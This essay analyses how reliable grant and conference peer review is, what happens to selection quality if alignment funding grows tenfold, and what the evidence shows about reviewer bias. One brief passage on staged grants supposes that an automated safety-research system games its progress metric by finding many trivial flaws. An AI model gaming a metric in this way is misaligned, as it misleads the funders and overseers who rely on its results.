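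With 500 awards, though, the funder supports 49 of the 50 proposals in the true top 5%, up from 22. If a few excellent projects produce most of the value in alignment research, catching nearly all of them may well be worth funding many ordinary ones too. The model can't show whether it is, because it ranks proposals against one another and has no absolute standard for whether an average project is worth $1 million. Coefficient Giving expects to go on rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", so it does not plan to spend its additional money this way.

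Something similar happened at the NIH in 2009, when an economic stimulus law gave it an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25–30 billion. About $1.7 billion went to proposals that reviewers had rated worthy but that had missed the funding line. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared these with normally funded projects. Per dollar, publications from the below-line projects had 13.8% less citation impact. Their articles were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to reach the top 5% by citations, but the projects were no more likely to end without any publication.

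The NIH's heart, lung and blood institute studied its own share of the stimulus. As Wang recounts, Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 grants below the line with 458 above it and found similar citation impact per dollar. The two results are compatible, because a study with only 165 grants below the line could easily miss a gap of 14%. Both suggest that quality falls slowly just below the line. Neither is strong evidence about tenfold growth, which would require a funder to go much further down its list of rejected applications than the NIH did with the stimulus.

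### More applicants for the same reviewers

More funding attracts more applicants. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, and the supply of qualified reviewers did not keep pace. If a grant programme's applicants grow tenfold while the same number of reviewers each do the same number of reviews, the average falls from three reviews per proposal to 0.3.

With only 0.3 reviews available per proposal, the funder has to choose how to use its reviewers' time. It could draw 3,000 of the 10,000 proposals at random, give each one review and fund the best 500. About 17% of the awards would then go to the truly best proposals, and 7,000 proposals would go unread. Or it could have reviewers skim every proposal in a tenth of the time. If the information gained from a reading shrinks in proportion to the time spent, putting k = 0.3 into the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability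 of 0.11, and about 16% of the awards go to the truly best proposals. That estimate is probably too low, since the first few minutes with a proposal tend to be the most informative. But even if a skim were as good as one full review, the share would be only 27%, compared with 44% before the growth.

Keeping three reviews per proposal would require 30,000 reviews. At two hours each, Arbuzov's working figure for reviewing a conference paper properly, they would take about 30 person-years. The low estimate for the number of people who investigate AI safety grants full time is also 30, and they also have other work.

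The applicants' time is an even bigger cost. Schweiger and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the total cost of a grant competition, reviewers and panels 10%, and administrators 5%. Studies in various disciplines estimate that one proposal takes 25 to 50 days of work. Ten thousand full proposals would therefore take at least 250,000 days, or more than a thousand person-years, much of it from people who could have been doing the research. A short first form, like the one UK AISI used, saves applicants much of this time.

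The calculation also assumes that the new applicants are as good as the old ones. If the money mainly attracts people with little background in alignment, many of their proposals will be easy to reject, and the error rate will be lower than 83%. But then the number of excellent proposals will not have grown tenfold, and a funder that insists on making 500 awards will again have to fund weaker work.

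### The same number of grants, each ten times larger

Spending the same amount through larger grants takes fewer evaluators. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 average of about $1.8 million per grant, a field spending $5.5 billion a year would have to make about 3,000 grants, or 50 to 100 for each of the 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers. At $18 million per grant, it would make about 300, or five to ten each. Coefficient is already moving toward larger grants. Most of its grants over $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI and biosecurity, date from 2026.

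Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to make alignment more rigorous, partly by using AI systems to help with the theory. Resolution lists among its founders Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at UK AISI, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The $160 million is close to what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024, and more than four times what UK AISI and its partners divided among 60 projects.

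In the model, making grants larger doesn't change the share of awards that go to the wrong applicants, but the value of avoiding an error rises with the size of the grant. With 100 applicants and ten awards, going from three reviewers per application to five requires 200 extra reviews and raises the expected number of right awards from 5.1 to 5.9. If each grant is $1 million, this moves about $800,000 to better projects, which may not justify the effort. If each grant is $100 million, the same 200 reviews move $80 million. A funder that uses large grants to save evaluator time should therefore spend some of the saved time on evaluating each application more thoroughly.

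Luck also matters more when there are few awards. If 5.1 of ten awards are expected to be right, getting anywhere from two to eight right would be unremarkable. One year's results could therefore make a good evaluation process look bad or a bad one look excellent.

The MacArthur Foundation uses many evaluators for 100&Change, its competition for a single $100 million grant. In the first round, it gave every valid application to five judges and adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient judges. MacArthur's *Judges Reflections* reports 413 judges for 801 submissions. Its *Ambitious Bold Intentional Experts Champion Inspiring Ideas* reports 259 judges for 500 applications in a more recent round. The comparison with Coefficient is loose, because MacArthur was choosing among strangers working on everything from public health to the arts, while Coefficient was assessing one team in a field its staff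 know well. Still, five independent scores on a $100 million decision would cost little compared with the sum at stake, and they would show how far the evaluators disagree.

A funder can also limit the damage by paying in stages. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. This protects Coefficient if Resolution grows more slowly than planned. It offers less protection if Resolution hires excellent people who pursue an idea that doesn't work, because neither condition concerns research results.

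A proposal circulating among alignment researchers would tie the stages to results. It covers grants for automated safety research, where most of the money buys AI labour and computing power. A team would get about $5 million for a year and agree with the funder on what would count as evidence that its method improves with more spending. If the evidence appeared, the team would get $14 million and then $108 million, possibly within months. The funder would then decide on the largest grant based on what the team had done with the first $19 million, which should be far more informative than rereading the plan.

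The weak point is the measure of progress. Suppose a team counts the distinct flaws its system finds in AI models, and the system learns to find many trivial ones. The measure will look good at $5 million and better at $19 million, and both funder and team will overestimate progress at every stage. The proposal acknowledges this risk and treats a failed measure as a reason to stop, but someone has to notice the failure, preferably a person who did not help choose the measure.

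### Where another review changes the decision

So far every proposal has had the same number of reviews, which is wasteful. After one review with a reliability of 0.3, a proposal's chance of being in the true top tenth is:

- about 1% if it scored at the 10th percentile
- 6% if it scored at the median
- 24% if it scored at the 90th percentile, right at the funding line
- 50% if it scored at the 99th percentile

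After one review, a second review of the lowest-scoring proposals will almost never change the outcome. For higher-scoring proposals it often will, even when the first review was glowing, because one glowing review predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss. A selective funder should therefore use its extra reviews on all proposals near or above the funding cutoff until the top scores stabilize.

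Here is what that achieves with 1,000 applicants and 100 awards:

| Procedure | Total reviews | Awards to the truly best 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One review each | 1,000 | 35 |
| Three reviews each | 3,000 | 51 |
| One each, then three more for the top 300 | 1,900 | 52 |
| One each, then five more for the top 400 | 3,000 | 59 |
| Five reviews each | 5,000 | 59 |

Giving extra reviews only to selected proposals does as well as giving every proposal three reviews, with over a third less reviewing, or five reviews, with two fifths less. But when the funder makes its first cut from 1,000 proposals to 300 after one review each, it drops about 31 of the truly best 100. Those 31 make up only 4% of the 700 rejections, so a funder that checked a sample of its rejected proposals might conclude that the screening was working well.

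*Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes how the artificial intelligence conference AAAI reviewed papers in two stages in 2021. Each of 7,133 papers first got two reviews. The organisers rejected a paper at this stage only if both reviews were negative and the reviewers were sufficiently confident, which removed 2,615 papers (37%). This freed reviewers to write more reviews of the remaining papers, most of which ended up with at least four.

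Another 231 papers had gone through to the second phase regardless of their scores, because a review was missing or the reviewers were unsure, and 16 of these were eventually accepted. Leyton-Brown and colleagues used this group to estimate that 2.9% of the papers rejected early would have been accepted after a full review. That is about 75 papers, or roughly one for every twenty the conference accepted. The loss is much smaller than in the example above, partly because AAAI required two confident rejections and accepted 21% of papers. The estimate also relies on the conference's later decisions being right, so it leaves out papers that both phases would have misjudged.

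Targeting extra reviews works only if the first look is reasonably informative. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) tried to identify borderline papers before any human had read them, by having a language model compare papers in pairs. Of the 30% of papers the model marked as borderline, 41% were, compared with 30% for a random choice. For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, they estimate that giving those reviews to the marked papers would improve about 24 more decisions than assigning them at random. This may be an overestimate, because their method counts any decision an extra review would change as an improvement.

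Arbuzov and colleagues are more optimistic about quick first looks. In their design, authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, with twenty readers for each summary, and only the top 30% of submissions get full reviews. In simulation, this accepts 81% of the papers that belong in the top quarter, compared with 63% today, and takes a little over half of the hours. This assumes that six minutes with a summary are as informative as two hours with a paper, which nobody has tested. If the quick rankings are three times as noisy as assumed, the figure drops to 71%, still above today's. A stripped-down version matches today's accuracy in a third of the hours under the original assumption, but falls to 52% with the noisier rankings. A funder that cuts hours this far has no margin for error if the first stage is worse than it hoped.

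These measures suit a funder whose workload has grown by half, or one that relies on single investigators. Such a funder could ask a second grantmaker for an independent opinion on close calls only, and could draw lots for the closest. The measures don't help a funder with ten times the applicants, because its 3,000 reviews are too few to give each proposal even one.

### What the model leaves out

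In the model, reviewers' errors are independent, so it leaves out any bias they share, such as a weakness for polished writing. When Arbuzov and colleagues added an effect like this to their simulation of current reviewing, two committees agreed on 56% of accepted papers, up from about 50%, but the acceptance rate for papers in the true top 3–10% fell from 75% to 66%.

Bartoš and Martinková tested their model under several departures from its assumptions. When some reviewers were habitually harsher than others and scored different proposals, the model overestimated how well funders that make few awards select proposals. When true quality was skewed, with a few proposals far better than the rest, it generally underestimated how well these funders select, because outstanding proposals are easier to spot.

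Proposal quality is probably skewed rather than normally distributed. Schweiger and colleagues note that highly productive research is rare and that major breakthroughs are rarer still. The wrong-award share ignores this, since it counts missing the best proposal of the decade the same as missing the hundredth best of the year. Even if quality is normally distributed, a proposal in the true top 1% has about an 85% chance of an award when there are three reviewers and 10% of proposals are funded, compared with 51% for the top 10% as a whole. So the wrong-award share may exaggerate the harm, provided that reviewers can recognise an exceptional proposal.

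That proviso is the biggest gap. In the model, "true quality" means only what reviewers would agree on if there were enough of them, and they could all be wrong about which research will matter. If their collective opinion correlates at 0.5 with what the projects later achieve, then with three reviewers and 10% of projects funded, the share of awards going to the projects that turn out best falls from 51% to about 25%. Going from three reviewers to ten then raises that share by about four points instead of 18.

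## Do high scores predict good research?

High scores predict good research on average, but only weakly. Projects and papers with high scores tend to earn more citations. Reviewers may be better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. Among the NIH's best-scored grants, scores explain only about 1% of the variation in citations. Nobody has published a comparable test for alignment grants.

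Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so their scores need to be checked against how the work turns out. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2014, did this seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), comparing the review scores of that year's submissions with their citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was clearly positive. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives it as 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at picking out the strong ones.

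Range restriction explains some of this contrast, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, and the correlation were 0.22 among the rejected papers, we would expect about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The actual correlation among the accepted papers was lower, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### The dispute over NIH grants

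The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, where 5 means the top 5%. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the research.

Li and Agha tested whether the panels were just rewarding well-known applicants, whose work other researchers would have cited anyway. They adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations and grants, as well as their experience and institution. Among grants from the same panel and year, a score ten points worse went with about 20% fewer citations before these adjustments and 15% fewer after them. The panels had apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

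Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations.

Both findings can be true, because one is about averages and the other is about individual grants. A short calculation with Fang's figures shows how:

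1. Each percentile point was worth about 9.6 citations. A grant with a score of 5 therefore collected on average 96 more citations than one with a score of 15. That is a large difference, since the average grant in Li and Agha's full dataset collected 291.
2. Individual grants typically missed the predicted number by about 600 citations, because a few collected thousands and many collected hardly any.
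3. Scores in this group had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which is worth 54 citations. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, and squaring that gives 0.008, or about 1% of the variation.

A funder that compared citations for a thousand grants scored 5 and a thousand scored 15 would see the difference clearly. With 50 grants in each group, random variation would probably hide it. Alignment funders together make a few hundred grants a year, so even if their judgements were as good as the NIH's, they would struggle to prove it from their own citation records.

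Fang and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen highly cited grant had a better score than a randomly chosen less cited one 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They add that if the NIH funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. That looks too high, because the 54% figure implies about 53%. Scores are whole numbers, so the cutoff they used may have let in more than half of the grants.

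The very best scores did predict more citations. In Fang's analysis, grants with scores of 2 or better earned clearly more citations than the rest. Li and Agha also found the link steepest among the best-scored grants, and a score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. This is some evidence that reviewers can recognise an exceptional proposal, although 17% of the grants with a perfect score of 0 received no citations.

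Smaller studies have found mixed results. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* covers 6,873 heart research grants and reports a modest link between scores and highly cited articles. Among the 227 funded biomedical applications in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, those with the best average scores received about twice the usual number of citations. These applications typically had ten reviewers each, which probably made the averages more reliable than most. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*, a study of 117 Hungarian research groups, found almost no correlation between panel scores and later publications, but a sample that small could easily miss a weak correlation.

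### Why funded grants cannot settle it

These grant studies all leave out unfunded applications. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that this makes the studies invalid as tests of peer review. Of the 39,337 NIH applications they examined, 17% won funding, and 97% of the winners had scores of 30 or better.

A test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots illustrates the problem. Across all candidates, test scores correlated 0.64 with passing the course. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. Anyone who saw results only for that top group would have thought the test nearly useless.

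The standard correction for range restriction raises Fang's correlation from 0.09 to about 0.19 across all applicants. If a funder's scores predicted results that well and it funded 10% of proposals, about 17% of its awards would go to the 10% of projects that would turn out best. A random draw would give 10%, and the example at the end of the previous section, which assumed scores that predict results better, gave 25%. The correction is rough because it assumes bell curves, and citations are far from that shape. It would also have underestimated the drop in Thorndike's case, predicting a fall only to about 0.34.

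NIH staff also don't fund applications strictly by score. About 15% of the awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would not have been funded on score alone. For every application the NIH funded with a score between 35 and 40, it turned down more than thirty others in the same range. If staff picked the best of them, the funded ones were better than their scores suggest, and a study of funded grants will underestimate how well scores predict good research.

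Li and Agha's data fit this explanation. Among the 1% of funded grants with scores worse than 50, those with worse scores earned more citations. This is modest evidence for the kind of discretion Coefficient Giving's grantmakers use. However, NIH staff rarely made these exceptions, and they had a panel's written critiques when they did.

The NIH also cut budgets and shortened projects, especially for applications with worse scores. Those projects had less money and time to produce papers, which makes the scores look more predictive than they were. Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger.

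*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* defends studies of funded grants. It argues that if scores contain information, better scores should go with better results even among funded applications, and that awards to low-scoring applications help by widening the range of scores. This is a fair reply to the claim that such studies show nothing, but they still can't show how many excellent projects a funder turned away. Lindner and Nakamura say that to find out, a funder would have to support projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. Funders that draw lots among shortlisted proposals already produce some data of this kind, though only for the upper part of the range.

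### The grants below the line

The NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) planned to use its share of the 2009 stimulus money to extend its funding line from about the 15th percentile to the 25th for projects that could make significant advances in two years. It planned to go as far as the 35th percentile for early-career researchers.

*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared these grants with new ones that had met the usual funding cutoff in the same year. It adjusted each article's citations for subject, type and year of publication, then calculated each grant's citation impact per $1 million.

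| | Above the usual line | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median budget | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Publications by May 2014 | 3,895 | 996 |
| Publications per grant | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Range of the middle half of grants | 0.75 to 4.10 | 0.73 to 4.68 |

The difference in impact per dollar had a P value of 0.61, so if the two groups were really alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 61% of the time. The study found no evidence of a difference, but that doesn't prove the groups are equal. A rough calculation from the ranges in the table suggests that the true median for grants below the line could have been anywhere from 25% lower to 35% higher.

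Dividing by cost also tends to favor small grants. If a laboratory with twice the money produces less than twice as much, the smaller grant will look more efficient even when its idea is no better. Timing may also have helped the stimulus grants. The typical grant above the line was just ending when the researchers counted papers, so some of its papers had not yet appeared.

Park and colleagues studied a much larger sample from across the NIH, with 2,790 projects below the line and 9,866 regular ones, and found the 13.8% gap described in the previous section. The gap nearly vanished when they adjusted for team size, past grants and the applicants' institutions. They suggest that the NIH may have had little insight beyond such visible facts, which fits poorly with Li and Agha's result.

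Their adjustment for team size may have removed too much, because it partly adjusts for success. They measured team size by counting the authors on a project's publications, and successful projects usually publish more and so list more authors. Their comparison also includes the NIH's best projects in the regular group, so the gap between proposals just above and just below the line was probably smaller than 13.8%.

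### What became of rejected papers

A rejected grant proposal may never become a project, so Wang studied rejected papers instead. The study covers 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, and it compares several rules for filling extra places. Each rule ranked a year's rejected papers and selected those at the top. Wang then checked how the selected papers ranked among all of that year's submissions by citations over about two years.

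The table gives the results when the number of extra places was 10% of the conference's accepted papers. The figures are percentile points above or below what a lottery among the rejected papers would achieve.

| Rule | Difference from a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
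| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule imitates a golden ticket by favouring papers whose best score is far above their second best, after adjusting for the average. This rule and the average score differ by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09).

The highest single score did well mainly because papers with one very high score tend to have a high average too. When Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score's advantage disappeared. Wang also paired papers with the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, those papers came out just 0.17 percentile points ahead.

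Wang also tested whether lone support and a lottery were practically equal, which the stimulus study's P value could not show. They count as practically equal if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 percentile points of zero. The interval met this condition with 10% extra places (−3.3 to 0.6) but narrowly missed it with 5% (−5.5 to 0.5). The margin should be set in advance, but Wang chose it after seeing preliminary results, which weakens the test a little.

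For a funder with somewhat more money, these results favour continuing down the existing list, but they don't rule out golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket may use it carefully, drawing on knowledge that scores miss. Golden tickets might also catch an occasional breakthrough even if they do no better on average. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given them to its reviewers since 2017, so its records could help show whether they work.

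The average score's advantage over a lottery shrank as places were added, from 10.7 points with 1% more places to 6.6 with 10% more. The conference data can't test a tenfold budget, which would mean 900% more places, because the conference rejected far too few papers to fill them.

Growth can also make scores less informative. ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers in 2023 and 40,458 for its 2027 conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' first opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19 over that period. Reviewers disagreed no more than before, at least up to 2025, but fewer papers stood out and more were close to the acceptance threshold. In the paper's simulations, the chance that ICLR would reject a paper from the true top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

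In the model, the share of accepted papers that deserved their places fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Only 0.7 points came from noisier opinions. The rest came from how the conference handled the extra load, with fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale of four levels instead of six. A grant programme under similar pressure could at least keep its finer scale, which takes no extra reviewer time.

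### Asking the authors

Authors may know things about their work that reviewers miss. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues asked researchers with several submissions to the 2023 machine learning conference ICML to rank their own papers, then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of these papers.

Among accepted papers, authors' favourites averaged 27 citations and their lowest-ranked papers 14. When the same authors' papers were sorted by final review score, the gap was smaller, 26 against 18, and could have been due to chance. Among rejected papers, authors' favourites again had twice the citations of their lowest-ranked papers, while the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest hardly differed. The most cited paper in the study, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

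Authors probably promote their favourite papers more, which would earn those papers citations whatever their quality. Su and colleagues also stress that authors had ranked 17 of the 22 most cited papers first, but chance alone would produce about half, since an author with two papers has to rank one of them first.

A funder could copy the idea by asking a laboratory that submits three proposals which one it would keep. This takes almost no evaluator time, but it only helps to choose among one applicant's proposals, and applicants might be less candid if funding depended on their answer.

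### What citations leave out

Nearly all of this evidence uses citations as the measure of success. Lindner and Nakamura object that researchers often cite a paper because it supports their argument, whether or not it is the most relevant or reliable one. Studies with striking positive results therefore get more citations than equally sound studies that find little or nothing. Even results from papers with more than a thousand citations sometimes fail to replicate.

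Citation databases can also mislead, especially about recent papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes two counts of citations to the same 123 papers over their first twelve months. The earlier count found no citations for 57% of the papers, but the later one, which used a more complete index, reduced that to 8%. In the more complete index, human reviewers' ten favourites among 126 papers included 5 of the 13 most cited, compared with about one on average for ten papers picked at random.

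Wang found no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The ranking of the rules held under three different assumptions about the missing citation counts, but the real counts could still change it.

Conference papers are also probably easier to judge than grant proposals, because reviewers can see a paper's results but have to guess whether a proposal will produce any. Alignment funders also have to decide what a good result would be. For example, a project that shows a popular safety method fails might save other teams years of work, yet get few citations because those teams drop the method.

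## Which people and ideas do reviewers favour?

Reviewers tend to favour established researchers at well-funded institutions and to mark down very novel ideas. The evidence on gender and race is less clear. Women do about as well as men in many programmes, but worse when reviewers mainly judge the applicant. Black scientists in the United States win grants much less often than white scientists, yet an experiment that changed only the names on proposals found little or no bias. None of these studies covers alignment grants.

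### Why more reviewers don't remove a bias

Averaging more scores leaves a shared bias at full size, and its effect on awards can even grow.

Suppose every reviewer takes a quarter or half a point off proposals from one small group of applicants, whose work is as good as everyone else's. The table gives the group's chance of an award when the funder supports 10% of all proposals. These rough estimates assume a single-reviewer reliability of 0.3 and the typical spread of NIH scores on a nine-point scale.

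| Reviewers per proposal | No penalty | Quarter-point penalty | Half-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 10% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.3% | 3.7% |

A half-point penalty lowers an applicant's rank more with ten reviewers than with one. Averaging ten scores reduces the effect of luck, so applicants' averages lie closer together and losing half a point drops an applicant behind more competitors.

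A gap in success rates can have causes other than bias. Groups of applicants may differ in field, experience or the help they had with writing. Researchers can adjust for these differences, though they may miss some, or they can put different names on the same proposal and see whether the scores change.

### Gender

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) estimated that a woman applying for a postdoctoral fellowship from the Swedish Medical Research Council had to be 2.4 times as productive as a man to get the same competence score. Universities and funders across Europe and North America have repeated the figure since.

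The finding of a large penalty for women has not held up well. *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?* (Sandström) reproduced the calculation, but the effect largely disappeared in a model that allowed for differences between committees and fields. For example, preclinical researchers often published in international journals, while those in behavioural and social medicine often used national ones. An earlier note published with the data, *Reproducibility* (Sandström, 2024), reported a disadvantage for men. If the choice of adjustment can turn a large penalty for women into one for men, we can't conclude much from the data either way. The sample is also small. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), which used language models to rescore the applications, worked with 142.

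In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research split its grant programme in two. According to *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019), the quality of the science made up 75% of the score in one new programme, and the applicant's leadership and expertise made up 75% in the other. Holly Witteman and colleagues (2019) compared the results of almost 24,000 applications from 2011 to 2016. When reviewers concentrated on the project, women had a 12.1% chance of funding and men 12.9%, according to The Hospitalist. When they concentrated on the applicant, women had an 8.8% chance and men 12.7%.

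Unity Health Toronto's *Study suggests a gender gap in federal funding to scientists* (2019) calls this a natural experiment, but researchers were not randomly assigned to the two programmes. The larger gap could mean that reviewers underrate women. It could also mean that women had weaker records on paper because they had received less money and support earlier in their careers, a problem that fairer reviewing would not fix.

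Evidence from elsewhere mostly fits the Canadian pattern. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* describes a Dutch programme for early-career researchers in which reviewers rated men higher than women as researchers, but did not rate men's proposals higher. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, concludes that women apply for fewer grants and smaller sums, but succeed about as often as men unless reviewers focus on the researcher.

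*Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (2019), a preprint that examined 38,250 reports, found that Swiss reviewers gave women lower scores than men, though field and institution explained part of the difference. It also suggested that a review form introduced in 2011 may have put more emphasis on track record. At the NIH, by contrast, white women had a slight advantage over men in winning the main research grants, according to the University of Kansas's *KU study finds race, not gender, is key factor in NIH awards* (2016).

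### Race

Racial gaps at the NIH are larger. Donna Ginther and colleagues (2011) found that the agency funded 29.3% of applications from white scientists and 16.1% of those from Black scientists between 2000 and 2006. About ten percentage points of the gap remained after they adjusted for training, employers, publications and earlier awards.

Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, used 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 to look for the stages at which the gap arises. By then, success rates had fallen to 17.7% for white scientists and 10.7% for Black scientists. The differences arose before NIH staff made the final decisions. Panels discussed 57.4% of white scientists' applications but only 44.0% of Black scientists', and gave worse scores to the Black scientists' applications they did discuss. NIH staff then treated applications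 with similar scores alike.

Topic also mattered. Hoppe's team used software to sort the applications into 150 topics, and eight of these held 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists. Many of these proposals concerned health disparities and work with patients, and six of the eight topics had success rates well below the NIH average. Among discussed applications, adjusting for topic narrowed the racial gap in awards from 3.2 percentage points to 2.5, or by about 21%. The paper's summary applies this figure to the whole funding gap, which overstates the effect of topic, because the larger gap, in the share of applications that reached discussion, shrank only from 8.6 points to 8.2.

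Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the first-time applications in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*. Panels discussed 47.2% of applications on the topics Black scientists most often chose and 45.8% of the rest, and the scores were almost the same. These results contradicted the suspicion of Hoppe and colleagues, who included Lauer, that reviewers disliked these topics. The NIH consists of separate institutes with their own budgets, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 15%. Applications on the topics Black scientists chose tended to go to institutes with low rates. After adjusting for those rates, Lauer's team found no link between topic and funding.

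A funder can therefore disadvantage a group by how it divides its budget, even if its reviewers treat every topic alike. But this accounts for only a small part of the racial gap. Adjusting for the institutes' success rates shrank the estimated effect of race by about 14%.

The most direct test of reviewers is *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took 48 real NIH proposals, half of them funded, and replaced the applicants' names with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Each of 412 scientists then reviewed three proposals. The names made no detectable difference to the scores. The researchers repeated the analysis in 4,536 reasonable ways, and 99.7% of the estimates showed no significant bias in favour of white or male applicants.

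The researchers also tested whether any bias was smaller than half a point, and found that it was. They considered half a point small because the stronger and weaker proposals differed by two points. At a selective funder with three reviewers, though, losing half a point cuts an applicant's chances by more than half, as the table above shows. The result makes a large bias in first-round scores unlikely, but the test was not designed to rule out a quarter-point penalty, which would still matter.

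The reviewers also knew they were in a study, and they had lighter workloads than in a real grant review, where each reviewer reads about ten proposals. Forscher's team changed only the applicants' names. If reviewers prefer applicants with famous supervisors or well-equipped laboratories, and white scientists have these more often, the experiment would not detect the resulting advantage.

### Earlier success

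Winning one grant makes it easier to win the next. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch early-career researchers who had scored just above and just below a funding cutoff. The two groups should have been almost equally good, but over the next eight years the winners collected more than twice as much research money. Reviewers weren't responsible for the whole gap, which arose partly because the losers applied less often afterwards.

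Hoppe and colleagues found something similar at the NIH, where adjusting for the number of earlier applications and awards reduced the racial gap among discussed applications by 20%. They suspect a vicious cycle in which missing a grant leaves a scientist with fewer resources and a weaker case next time. In their data, Black scientists who won a first grant quickly closed much of the gap in highly cited papers.

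An applicant's institution seems to matter too. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) found that applications from the institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse on the nine-point scale, after adjusting for race, gender and career stage. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since poorer institutions can offer less equipment and less help with the application. Reviewers also gave scores about 0.45 points worse when they guessed that an applicant came from one of these institutions. But they guessed after scoring, so reviewers who disliked a proposal may have assumed that it came from a less well-funded institution.

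### New ideas and nearby ones

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading American medical school and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists can see more of the flaws. Wang cites the study as showing that reviewers mark down work far from their own field, but it found the opposite.

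Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, seems to disagree with Boudreau's team. Li found that NIH panels favoured applicants whose work their permanent members had cited. These reviewers were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in their own area, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. The two studies measure different things, since a reviewer may be strict about proposals on a familiar topic and still favour the researchers whose work they build on. NIH reviewers also had more at stake, because an award in their own area helps it grow.

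Reviewers seem to dislike risk as well as novelty. Wang cites work by Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) suggesting that the NIH penalises scientists who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. Wang also cites Guthrie and colleagues (2018), who reviewed 105 studies and concluded that the clearest effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work.

Whether reviewers are wrong to score novel projects lower depends on what the funder wants. Novel projects may fail more often, in which case a lower score fairly predicts their average result. But if a few succeed spectacularly, a funder looking for breakthroughs should care less about the average. This argument has some force in alignment, where nobody knows which approach will work.

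### Do the usual remedies work?

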